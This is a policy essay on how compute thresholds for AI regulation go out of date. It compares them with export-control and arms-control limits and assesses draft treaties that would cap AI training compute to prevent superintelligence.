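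Regulators can ask for the real figures but have few ways to check them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical way to verify a developer's report or detect an unreported training run.

The number of models above each threshold will probably grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) combined trends in spending, chip prices and the number of new models. It projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. A rule meant for a handful of companies would cover many more unless lawmakers raised the threshold.

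Raising the limit doesn't help for long. The computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ floating-point operations. If the trend continues, growth would cancel out that increase in about 17 months.

### Entry 4E091

In January 2025 BIS added AI model weights to the export control list. Weights are a model's parameters, stored as a file. Producing them takes thousands of chips and months of work, but anyone who obtains the file can copy it and send it anywhere. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards.

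The new entry, 4E091, covered weights from any model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Exporting them to any country required a licence, and BIS would presume refusal for most countries. Companies based in 18 partner countries and territories could receive weights under an exception if they took specified security measures. The entry also applied to models that foreign companies trained on American chips. It didn't stop foreign customers from using a model over the internet while the weights stayed where they were.

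The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two reasons for choosing 10²⁶. First, weights from smaller models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered such models, so controlling them would have been ineffective. Second, government experts agreed that the next generation of models would make dangerous activities significantly easier. These reasons correspond to the two bounds of the 1995 Stanford test, both set here at 10²⁶. BIS based the first bound on what anyone could see on the market. For the second, it cited the experts' agreement but published no measurements.

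The counting rules were more careful than those for most earlier limits. Developers had to count the computing used for fine-tuning and other later training, but not for collecting data. BIS exempted weights that their developer had published, and also modified versions of them if the extra training stayed below a limit. The entry set that limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of a reference figure, whichever was higher, but the number in BIS's accompanying explanation was 2 × 10²⁵. The entry's number is exactly a quarter of 10²⁶, so the other was probably a mistake.

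Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month BIS announced it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the entry. Morrison Foerster attributes the reversal to objections from industry and allied governments to the whole licensing system, so the removal is poor evidence that 10²⁶ was the wrong threshold.

### A limit tied to open models

4E091 also had a threshold that could rise by itself. BIS saw no point in guarding a closed model (one whose weights are secret) if anyone could download a better one. It therefore added an exclusion, which worked in three steps:

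1. Find the most capable model with published weights, using an average of widely used tests.
2. Estimate how many operations a developer would need to match it with the most efficient published methods.
3. Exclude every closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would in effect rise from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ without a new rule. Better methods could not lower it again. In 2000, GAO's auditors recorded a similar idea, which was to tie the limit on computers to a ranking of the world's fastest machines, but nobody adopted it.

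The exclusion could matter only if matching the best open model took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of open models have mostly caught up by using less computing more efficiently. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the strongest open models of mid-2025. It uses 32 billion parameters at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 3 percent of the threshold, so an open model like it would not have raised the limit.

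BIS wrote in its explanation of 4E091 that closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model" would be exempt, but the entry itself compared numbers of training operations, not capabilities. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If other abilities are similar, the best open models now match closed models from about May 2026 and are well ahead of Grok-3, from February 2025. Under the text of 4E091, xAI would still need a licence to export Grok-3's weights, unless matching the best open model took more than 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

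The opposite mistake was also possible, because a closed model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations could beat every open model and the company could still export its weights without a licence. Comparing models' test scores would have avoided both mistakes, but a company would not have known whether it needed a licence until it had trained the model.

With a gap of six or seven months, a new closed model would need a licence for only about half a year before an open model caught up, even if the comparison were perfect. As with the computer limits of 2002, the value of the control would depend on how useful a short delay is. It might be useful if defenders used the time well.

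### Getting more from the same computing

A fixed threshold lets more dangerous models through as developers learn to do more with fewer operations. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI, compared more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Suppose a model takes 10²⁵ operations today:

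| Halving time | Needed after one year | Needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²² |

DeepSeek's V3 offers a rough check on how quickly the computing needed to train a model falls. It appeared 21 months after GPT-4 and did better on most tests, but its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, against an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. That is a sixfold reduction, equivalent to the computing needed halving every eight months. The real gain was larger because V3 was the better model, but DeepSeek also used training material written by another of its models, which isn't quite the same as a more efficient method.

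Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT disputed the usual reading of such estimates in late 2025. Earlier work had implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team switched off individual improvements in small models to measure what each contributed. Together with estimates from other research, these measurements accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the remainder seemed to come from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the design it replaced grows with the amount of computing, so it helps a large developer far more than a small one.

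If they are right, the last column of the table is too pessimistic, especially the bottom figure. Savings that developers achieve at 10²⁵ operations may not carry over to someone working with 10²³. The switch to the transformer was also a single event that predated these laws. Still, V3 shows that large savings continued after 2023 at a scale that matters for the EU threshold. The threshold is certainly going out of date, but the pace is less certain than a figure of eight months suggests.

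A limit on training compute can also miss the more capable of two models released in the same summer. On Epoch AI's combined index of test results, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Grok 4, released in July, scored 147.4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's finding that GPT-5 took less pretraining, the long first stage of training, than GPT-4.5. Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth of Grok 4's total. This comparison leaves out GPT-5's later training, so GPT-5 may still be above 10²⁶ operations. But its total was probably below Grok 4's, in which case a threshold between the two would have covered Grok 4 and missed GPT-5.

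### Computing after training

A user can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or attempt the same problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that neither the AI Act's threshold nor the one in the 2023 executive order covered this computing. It suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ if it does more work per answer. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a hundredfold reduction in training computing would be attractive to a developer.

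V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token it writes, which takes about 74 billion operations. If a user has it try a problem 100 times, with 10,000 tokens of reasoning each time, the attempts take 7.4 × 10¹⁶ operations in total. Training V3 took 45 million times as many. A user with one hard problem can therefore multiply the computing per answer by thousands and still use a tiny fraction of what training took. For a company with millions of customers, the extra computing is not negligible, because every answer requires it.

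Extra attempts don't help much unless the user can tell which one is right. A programmer can run 100 versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a user with 100 plausible plans for a laboratory experiment may not be able to identify the right one. The method should therefore weaken a threshold more for hacking, where a computer can often check the result, than for biology.

Epoch AI found that the price of using a trained model to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

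California's law and 4E091 both included later rounds of training, such as the trial answers used to produce reasoning models, in the total, and so does the EU's counting method. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares proposals for international agreements, lists one with a limit of 10²³ for later training alone. Regulators could measure later training in the same way as the first stage. Computing by users is much harder to count, particularly if they have downloaded the model and run it on their own machines.

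### Learning from a larger model

A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, a method called distillation. The small model gains some of the large model's ability but takes much less computing to train.

In January 2025 DeepSeek further trained an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and programming tests. Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train the original model. If each example was 5,000 tokens long and DeepSeek trained on the set twice, the extra training took 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, or about 0.05 percent as many. At $2 or $3 an hour for a rented H100, the extra training would cost a few thousand dollars.

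BIS tried to address distillation in 4E091. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished material from one other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that material. If the other model's weights were secret, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trained a large model with secret weights using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and then a small one using 2 × 10²⁵, mostly on the large model's unpublished answers. The small model would have counted as at least 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations and needed a licence.

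A rule based on the share of operations would have covered a small model that learned mainly from a larger one, but not DeepSeek's method, in which distillation was a tiny last step. Such a rule has the same weakness as the threshold itself, because a few well-chosen examples can matter more than trillions of ordinary tokens.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead used cost, covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. If only the last step counted, DeepSeek's example would have cost less than a thousandth of that amount.

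Thresholds still have some use despite distillation, because somebody has to train the large model first, and the law can apply to that developer. But distillation can spread an ability to models far below the threshold soon after the first model above it appears.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of these thresholds mostly accept that the proxy is poor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it pragmatic and indirect, and values it because it is objective and lets regulators act early. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* treats 10²⁶ as a trigger for closer inspection, and expects lawmakers to raise it over time so that it covers only a few models. On this view, the threshold determines which models experts examine, and what happens next depends on what they find.

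This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, because little is lost if a developer fills in some forms and experts find nothing alarming. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the link between computing and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for thresholds to reduce risk reliably. *Beyond Training* takes the middle position that a threshold is useful for picking out models at the training stage but doesn't govern what people do with them afterwards.

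Raising the threshold over time makes it miss more of the dangerous models, since a model trained with 10²⁶ operations doesn't become safer when other companies train bigger ones. As in the hypothetical example of office and weapons computers, lawmakers would have to raise the threshold to keep inspections manageable but lower it to keep covering models that pose the same danger.

The European Commission can add models below 10²⁵ to the list, which partly solves the problem. Its research centre has also looked at other criteria. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) describes six reports on questions including safety tests and how many people a model reaches. Such criteria would catch some models that a compute threshold misses, though usually only after the developer has finished training them.

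The harm from a badly set compute threshold depends on what the threshold triggers. If it triggers a report, as in the 2023 executive order, a threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten causes some unnecessary paperwork and misses some information. Export control entry 4E091, which covered model weights, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but attached a presumption that licences would be refused, with no examination of what the model could do. The defence that a threshold is only a first filter for choosing which models to examine doesn't cover such a rule, because training compute largely determined the outcome.

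## Numbers that lasted and rules built to be revised

Most limits on computers, chips and AI models have gone out of date within a few years. But three limits on missiles and nuclear weapons still have the values governments set in the 1970s and 1980s.

### 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

In 1985 seven governments, including the United States, Britain and Japan, reached an interim agreement to restrict exports of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. According to NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, they defined these as missiles that could deliver a payload of at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. They announced the agreement in 1987 as the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which now has 35 members.

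The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* gives 500 kilograms as the nominal weight of a crude nuclear weapon. The 300-kilometre range was roughly the distance that mattered in the smallest regions where officials thought a nuclear war might happen.

Exporters can't rely on brochure figures alone, because a missile flies farther with a lighter warhead. If a missile carries 700 kilograms for 280 kilometres, officials have to work out how far it would fly with 500 kilograms. For drones and cruise missiles, they calculate range for a one-way flight at the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude.

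Makers have designed missiles to stay under the limit, as Nvidia did with chips. Russia offers an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. India and Russia advertised a range of 290 kilometres for their BrahMos missile, then extended it after India joined the regime in 2016.

The members first had to supplement the limit after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors found that Iraq had designed missile warheads for chemical and biological weapons, which can weigh much less than 500 kilograms. The members kept the numbers and added a test of purpose. They now presume they will refuse to export a missile of any size if they believe the buyer intends it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

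The limit has suited drones less well. The MTCR website lists reconnaissance drones alongside ballistic missiles, and the American Reaper drone easily exceeds both numbers, although its buyers want it for surveillance and small guided weapons. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to countries that the United States had turned down. Washington proposed an exemption for slower drones but could not get the other members to agree. In July 2020 it reinterpreted the rules on its own and stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of drones that fly below 800 kilometres per hour. In 2025 it began to review sales of large drones much like sales of crewed aircraft. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, welcomes a revision by the Trump administration but calls it insufficient, because many of the conditions of 1987 no longer exist.

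The limit also misses drones that do a great deal of damage. Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has used in large numbers against Ukraine, can fly well over 1,000 kilometres but carries a warhead of about 50 kilograms, so it falls into the regime's less restricted category.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Since the 1970s it has planned its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6.2 kilograms, and the IAEA's figure is higher to allow for losses during manufacture. For separated plutonium, the agency aims to detect a missing significant quantity within about a month.

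The figure describes an early bomb, and designers have long been able to use less. In 1994 the US Department of Energy declassified the statement that 4 kilograms could be enough. A year later Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that even the Nagasaki design would produce an explosion of about one kiloton with 3 kilograms. They wanted the agency to cut its figure to 1 kilogram.

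The agency has kept 8 kilograms as its significant quantity, probably in part because large flows of plutonium are hard to measure precisely. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If inspectors can measure that flow to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. They make up for this with cameras, seals and more frequent checks. With a limit of 1 kilogram, the same uncertainty would equal 80 significant quantities, and the agency would need far more inspections to meet its goal.

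### 150 kilotons

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was a political compromise that banned full-power tests of the largest warheads but let both countries continue most of their weapons work.

For years the two sides argued about measurement, because each had to estimate the other's tests from distant earthquake detectors. The same explosion produces a stronger signal in the hard rock of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. The seismologist John Murphy described the difference with two formulas, in which Y is the explosion's power in kilotons:

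Magnitude in Kazakhstan = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

Magnitude in Nevada = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ Y

A 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that signal would estimate more than 450 kilotons, three times the limit. American officials allowed for part of this difference, but in the 1980s they still accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 they agreed on better methods and brought the treaty into force.

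Both countries stopped testing soon afterwards, so the limit lost most of its importance without ever becoming wrong. It applied to the explosion itself rather than a proxy for it, and new technology doesn't change how much energy 150 kilotons is. Progress did weaken the limit's effect on weapons development, because designers could test a large warhead at reduced yield and calculate the rest, partly on the supercomputers that export officials were trying to control.

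### Do physical limits last longer?

| Limit | Value set | What it describes | What strained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km and 500 kg | 1985 | A crude nuclear warhead and a short strategic distance | Drones and lighter weapons |
| 8 kg of plutonium | 1970s | The material in an early bomb, plus losses | More efficient bombs |
| 150 kilotons | 1974 | The energy of an explosion | Disputes over measurement |
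| 195 MTOPS | 1991 | A supercomputer of the time | Ordinary computers, within two years |

Numbers tied to a physical effect have lasted longer in these cases, mainly because ordinary products didn't reach them. Advances in household appliances, for example, don't affect plutonium limits. The missile limit was based on the weight of a warhead, but it came under pressure when companies and armies found many other uses for large drones. Encryption limits were based on mathematics, but faster computers still made them obsolete.

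A physical basis protects a number less well against better methods. Plutonium behaves as it did in 1945, but a skilled designer needs less of it for a weapon. Some of these numbers have also lasted because they are hard to change. The MTCR needs consensus to amend its limit, and the IAEA would need more inspectors to enforce a lower one. Their age is therefore weak evidence that they are still set at the right level.

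### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, avoids the problem by defining chemical weapons without a numerical limit. It treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and amount fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on using toxic chemicals as weapons has held up well for both new and old chemicals. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any of the treaty's lists, but the treaty already prohibited its use as a weapon. Members added Novichok agents to the lists the following year. Factories make millions of tonnes of chlorine for water treatment and plastics, so banning it would be impractical. But when investigators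 concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on people, they didn't need to show that Syria had exceeded a limit on chlorine.

Inspectors can't measure intentions, however, so the convention also lists chemicals in three groups and sets numbers that determine what countries must declare and where inspectors go. A country may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous group in total, and only for permitted purposes. A factory that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of any one chemical in the least restricted group must declare it. If these numbers or lists go out of date, inspectors may look in the wrong places, but making a weapon remains illegal.

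Governments can also dispute what counts as a permitted purpose. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The convention allows toxic chemicals to be used for law enforcement, and its members argued over whether that covered such gases until 2021, when they voted, over Russia's objections, that it didn't. The definition had not gone out of date, but members took almost two decades to settle a question that they might have settled at once, rightly or wrongly, with a numerical limit.

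This uncertainty is a serious problem for exporters. A company can look up a chip's speed, but it may have no way to find out what its customer's customer intends to do with the chip. A definition by purpose works much better for deciding who broke the law than for deciding which of a thousand shipments to open.

### The indexing clause of 1979

Where governments do need numbers, they have tried to write rules that keep them current. In the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, the U.S. Congress included an "Indexing" clause under which Commerce Department regulations "may, where appropriate, provide for annual increases in the performance levels" of controlled goods. Goods below the new level would leave the list unless another agency objected and the department agreed with the objection.

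The clause had no formula and did not require anyone to raise a limit, and it seems to have had little effect. GAO's *Export Control Regulation Could Be Reduced Without Affecting National Security* (1982) found little justification for still licensing most low-technology exports. The government was carefully examining fewer than one in 17 of the applications it processed.

A clearer example is the supercomputer performance level of 100 Mflops, which the United States began using with Japan in 1984 and was still using in 1991. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), by experts advising the government, projected that desktop computers would pass that level within months, raising the number of sites to police from a few hundred to tens of thousands. It called for "a more flexible and timely indexing method", twelve years after Congress had authorised one.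 The Commerce Department could not have fixed this alone, because the supercomputer rules depended on Japan and most other computer limits depended on CoCom.

Some senators also worried about what indexing would release from control. In a June 1983 report, now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's folder *JGR/Export Administration*, a committee objected to an index linked only to Western commercial progress. It wanted officials to consider what the Soviet bloc's armed forces needed and how advanced their own technology was.

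If officials had raised the 100 Mflops limit by 40 percent a year from 1984, it would have reached about 1,050 Mflops in 1991, well above the speed of the desktops. But it would have passed the speed of a one-processor Cray X-MP by 1987, about when India could get one only under strict safeguards. Raising the limit this way would have spared the makers of ordinary computers, but it would also have released from control some of the machines that officials most wanted to watch.

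Congress later accepted the senators' point. The amended *Export Administration Act of 1979* made the expected needs of foreign armed forces one criterion for removing goods from control. It also required yearly reviews of some performance levels, including one that affected sales to China. Even so, the computer limits of the early 1990s were outdated. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* records that Congress repealed the whole section in August 2018.

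### Reviews and expiry dates

The 1979 act also required scheduled reviews, at least every three years for goods that CoCom controlled and every year for the rest. Congress later required a partial review every quarter, with every item reviewed at least once a year. But officials can review a limit on schedule without changing it.

Congress therefore attached consequences to some missed deadlines. For certain goods, an exporter could complain if officials had not reviewed an item for a year, and the item came off the list if officials then failed to complete a review within 90 days. Controls that the United States maintained alone for national security expired after six months, unless officials had found no foreign supplier or the President was negotiating to have other governments join the control.

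Expiry dates do little if renewal is easy. Under another part of the act, foreign policy controls expired after a year unless the President extended them, and the government came to extend them routinely.

The main panel behind the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) proposed making it hard to keep old items on CoCom's control list. CoCom decided by unanimity, so one member could block an item's removal. Under the proposal, a performance level would come off the list automatically eight years after a company first shipped a product that reached it, unless every member voted to keep it. The panel chose eight years because the West had, on average, been unable to keep a longer technological lead over the Soviet Union. The computer experts suggested periods that varied with price, from two years for products costing $4,000 or less to ten years for those costing $1 million or more.

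CoCom closed in 1994 without adopting the eight-year rule, but Cray's computers give a rough idea of how it would have worked. Cray began shipping the eight-processor Y-MP in 1988 and the 16-processor C90 in 1991. Their ratings under the CTP formula are about 3,700 and 21,200 MTOPS, respectively.

| | Level the eight-year rule would have released | Actual civilian limit for Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
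| End of 1996 | 3,700 MTOPS | 7,000 MTOPS |
| Early 2000 | 21,200 MTOPS | 20,000 MTOPS from March |

In 1996 the rule would have been somewhat too strict, since the Stanford group had estimated the year before that computers of up to 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could not be controlled. By 2000 it would have produced almost the same limit as the reports, forecasts and lobbying did. These figures could have been higher if another maker had a faster machine. Applied to AI chips, the same rule would lift controls on the A100's level of performance in 2028. The United States, however, opened the way for sales of the much faster H200 to China less than two years after Nvidia began shipping it.

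The eight-year rule's weakness is that it assumes the members' lead over their rivals stays steady. It would release an item on schedule even if no rival could make anything like it, unless all the members noticed and agreed in time to stop the release.

### Limits tied to the leading products

The computer experts of 1991 also supported an earlier study's idea of controlling only the most powerful few percent of computers, as measured by standard tests. Such a limit rises automatically as computers improve, as would one based on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, a proposal GAO recorded in 2000. Entry 4E091 later applied a similar idea to AI models by excluding those no better than the best open one, but the government dropped the entry before anyone had to rely on the exclusion.

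The slowest computer on the list of 500 reached about 1.6 teraflops in November 2005 and 1,650 teraflops in November 2021, so a limit tied to it might have risen a thousandfold. The Wassenaar limit rose 93-fold over the same period. The two limits would have started close together, since the initial Wassenaar limit of 0.75 WT equals 2.5 teraflops for a computer with ordinary processors. By 2021 the limit tied to the list would have been about seven times as high as the Wassenaar limit.

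Neither figure is obviously right. The list includes huge clusters that the Wassenaar limit was never meant to follow. A relative limit always covers the leading machines, even if they have become harmless, and releases those that fall behind, even if they are as dangerous as before. It also depends on whoever compiles the ranking. Chinese laboratories have stopped submitting their newest supercomputers to the list, so it no longer includes all the machines a limit would have to account for.

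BIS has chosen a more predictable method for the transistor limit on foundries. It has announced the increases in advance, so companies can plan around them. But the limit rises by only a third over four years, whereas the transistor count of Apple's main chip for tablets and laptops rose by three quarters between 2020 and 2024, from 16 billion to 28 billion.

### Powers to amend

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law. The Commission adopts an amendment, and the European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, a period they can extend by another three. This is much faster than passing legislation, but the threshold has not changed in the more than two years since the act entered into force.

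The act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. More efficient hardware could justify raising the threshold, while better algorithms could justify lowering it. The power to amend makes a change quicker once the Commission has decided which of these matters more.

Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. BIS, by contrast, can rewrite a chip limit within days. Its reversals over the H20 show that a government can use that speed for trade policy as easily as for keeping limits up to date.

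### Wassenaar since 2022

The Wassenaar Arrangement has regular reviews, technical experts and a yearly meeting that can change any performance limit on its control lists. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has been at odds with most other members over what the controls are for. Because changes require consensus, Russia can veto additions meant partly to keep technology from its own army.

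The members can still agree on less contentious changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries for lasers, cameras, seabed survey equipment and parachutes. The members also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they judged no longer militarily significant. They were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026.

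Governments have taken the blocked proposals elsewhere. In 2023 and 2024 Spain, France, Britain, Canada and the United States, among others, adopted nearly identical limits on quantum computers, which use the rules of quantum physics to speed up some calculations. The limits combine the number of qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, with the error rate of a basic operation:

| Working qubits | Licence needed if the error rate is at or below |
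|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 to 199 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

(Five further steps lie between 200 and 2,000.) Governments have not publicly explained why control starts at 34. In November 2025 Quantinuum introduced a computer with 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.8 in 1,000. With two more qubits it would have met the limit. Nothing suggests that the company chose 98 to stay below the limit, but the example shows that similar machines can fall on opposite sides of a step.

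The EU needed a way to adopt such controls together. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reported that the bloc's trade chief, Valdis Dombrovskis, welcomed plans to put them into EU law. SIPRI found that the EU had adopted such controls by the end of 2025. WorldECR (2024), a trade journal, reported that the United States and its allies were also considering a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia.

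Matching national controls are quicker, but no member has to join in, and each government can set its own date and exceptions. Members may add to the common list but not leave items out, so national controls help with only one of the two errors in an outdated list. A group of allies can add a limit on quantum computers without Russia, but raising an old limit on ordinary computers still takes Russia's consent. Without it, they can keep the old limit but exempt most sales from it, as the United States did with its 190,000 MTOPS exception in 2002.

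## Can a permanent ban on certain AI be defined by numbers?

In September 2026, US lawmakers presented a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills with the same aim in the United States and Britain. Superintelligence usually means AI that is much better than people at every kind of mental work.

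An inspector in a data centre can't measure that, least of all before the model is finished. The more detailed plans for a ban therefore rely on numbers, mainly training compute. The history of export limits suggests an argument against making such a ban permanent:

1. A number in the ban is a proxy for the danger.
2. As technology changes, the same number comes to stand for a different amount of danger.
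3. Unless somebody revises the number, the ban stops working.
4. Revising it well takes judgement, so somebody must have discretion over what the ban covers.
5. A permanent ban therefore can't have fixed terms and also stay effective.

### How well the record supports the argument

Supporters of a ban accept that the numbers are proxies. The most detailed plan is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit training compute as "an available proxy".

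The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition contains no number, and there is no unit for measuring an AI model's danger as there is for the power of a nuclear test. But the draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, an inspector would only need to check whether the training exceeded those limits.

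The link between a number and the danger it is meant to indicate shifts for every computing measure in the record, but much less for plutonium. AI training is among the fastest-changing cases.

A cautious limit has a margin, so it can keep working for a while without revision. Scher and colleagues set their cap at 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, partly to leave room for better methods. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, each factor of ten in the margin lasts about 27 months. If the danger begins at 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, a cap of 10²⁴ would be safe for about six years and eight months. But nobody knows where the danger begins, and MIRI calls the choice of 10²⁴ a gamble in a post explaining the thresholds.

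The weakest step in the argument is the claim that revising a limit requires discretion. A treaty could fix a schedule in advance, for example by cutting the cap to a third every year, and nobody would have to decide anything later. But the right rate is hard to choose. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over five years, a threefold yearly cut lowers the cap 243-fold, while a tenfold yearly cut lowers it 100,000-fold. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

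A formula could instead follow the best published methods, as the exclusion in entry 4E091 did. But under a ban, the most worrying method is one its inventor keeps secret. The formula would not account for that method, so somebody would still need the power to override the schedule.

The argument therefore counts against a treaty with permanently fixed numbers. It doesn't rule out one with a permanent purpose and numbers that can be changed, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The permanent parts of such a ban are its purpose and the institution that interprets it, and the ban's effect depends heavily on how that institution uses its power.

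### Draft treaties with a cap

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. Governments would "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He allowed no exceptions, even for governments and militaries.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a treaty with a cap as its main provision. Aguirre (2025), in *Chapter 8* of a longer essay, proposed preventing human-level general AI with limits of 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model, the speed of about 100,000 H100s. His training limit is a thousand times MIRI's. If the eight-month halving time is right, progress would cancel that difference in less than seven years.

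The MIRI draft has several thresholds:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval necessary |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report with code and data, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

Under the proposed treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It describes its numbers as guesses and suggests that a real treaty might leave such details out of the main text.

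The draft has no end date, but Scher and colleagues want the halt to last only until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. In the meantime, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a technical body would update the numbers, and the United States and China, the first members of an Executive Council, could each veto its decisions. In an emergency the head of the technical body, the Director-General, could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. All parties would meet every three years to review the treaty.

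If the computing needed for a dangerous model halves every eight months, it falls by 8 percent in 30 days and by a factor of 23 in three years. The treaty would therefore depend far more on the technical body's routine work than on conferences.

### Why a training cap has to go down

Export limits on computers mostly became too strict as ordinary products reached them. When officials raised a limit, manufacturers gained sales and licensing offices had less paperwork. Opponents could point only to a harm that was hard to measure.

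A fixed cap on training gradually becomes too loose, without anyone deciding to relax it. If the cap stays at 10²⁴ operations, after five years a developer could stay within it and train a model that would take 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations today. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap alone doesn't pause progress, because better data and algorithms continue to improve the models.

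To prevent this, officials would have to lower the cap, and every cut would forbid something that was legal the year before. A university whose research project became illegal would know exactly what it had lost, while everyone else would gain a somewhat lower chance of a disaster that hasn't happened.
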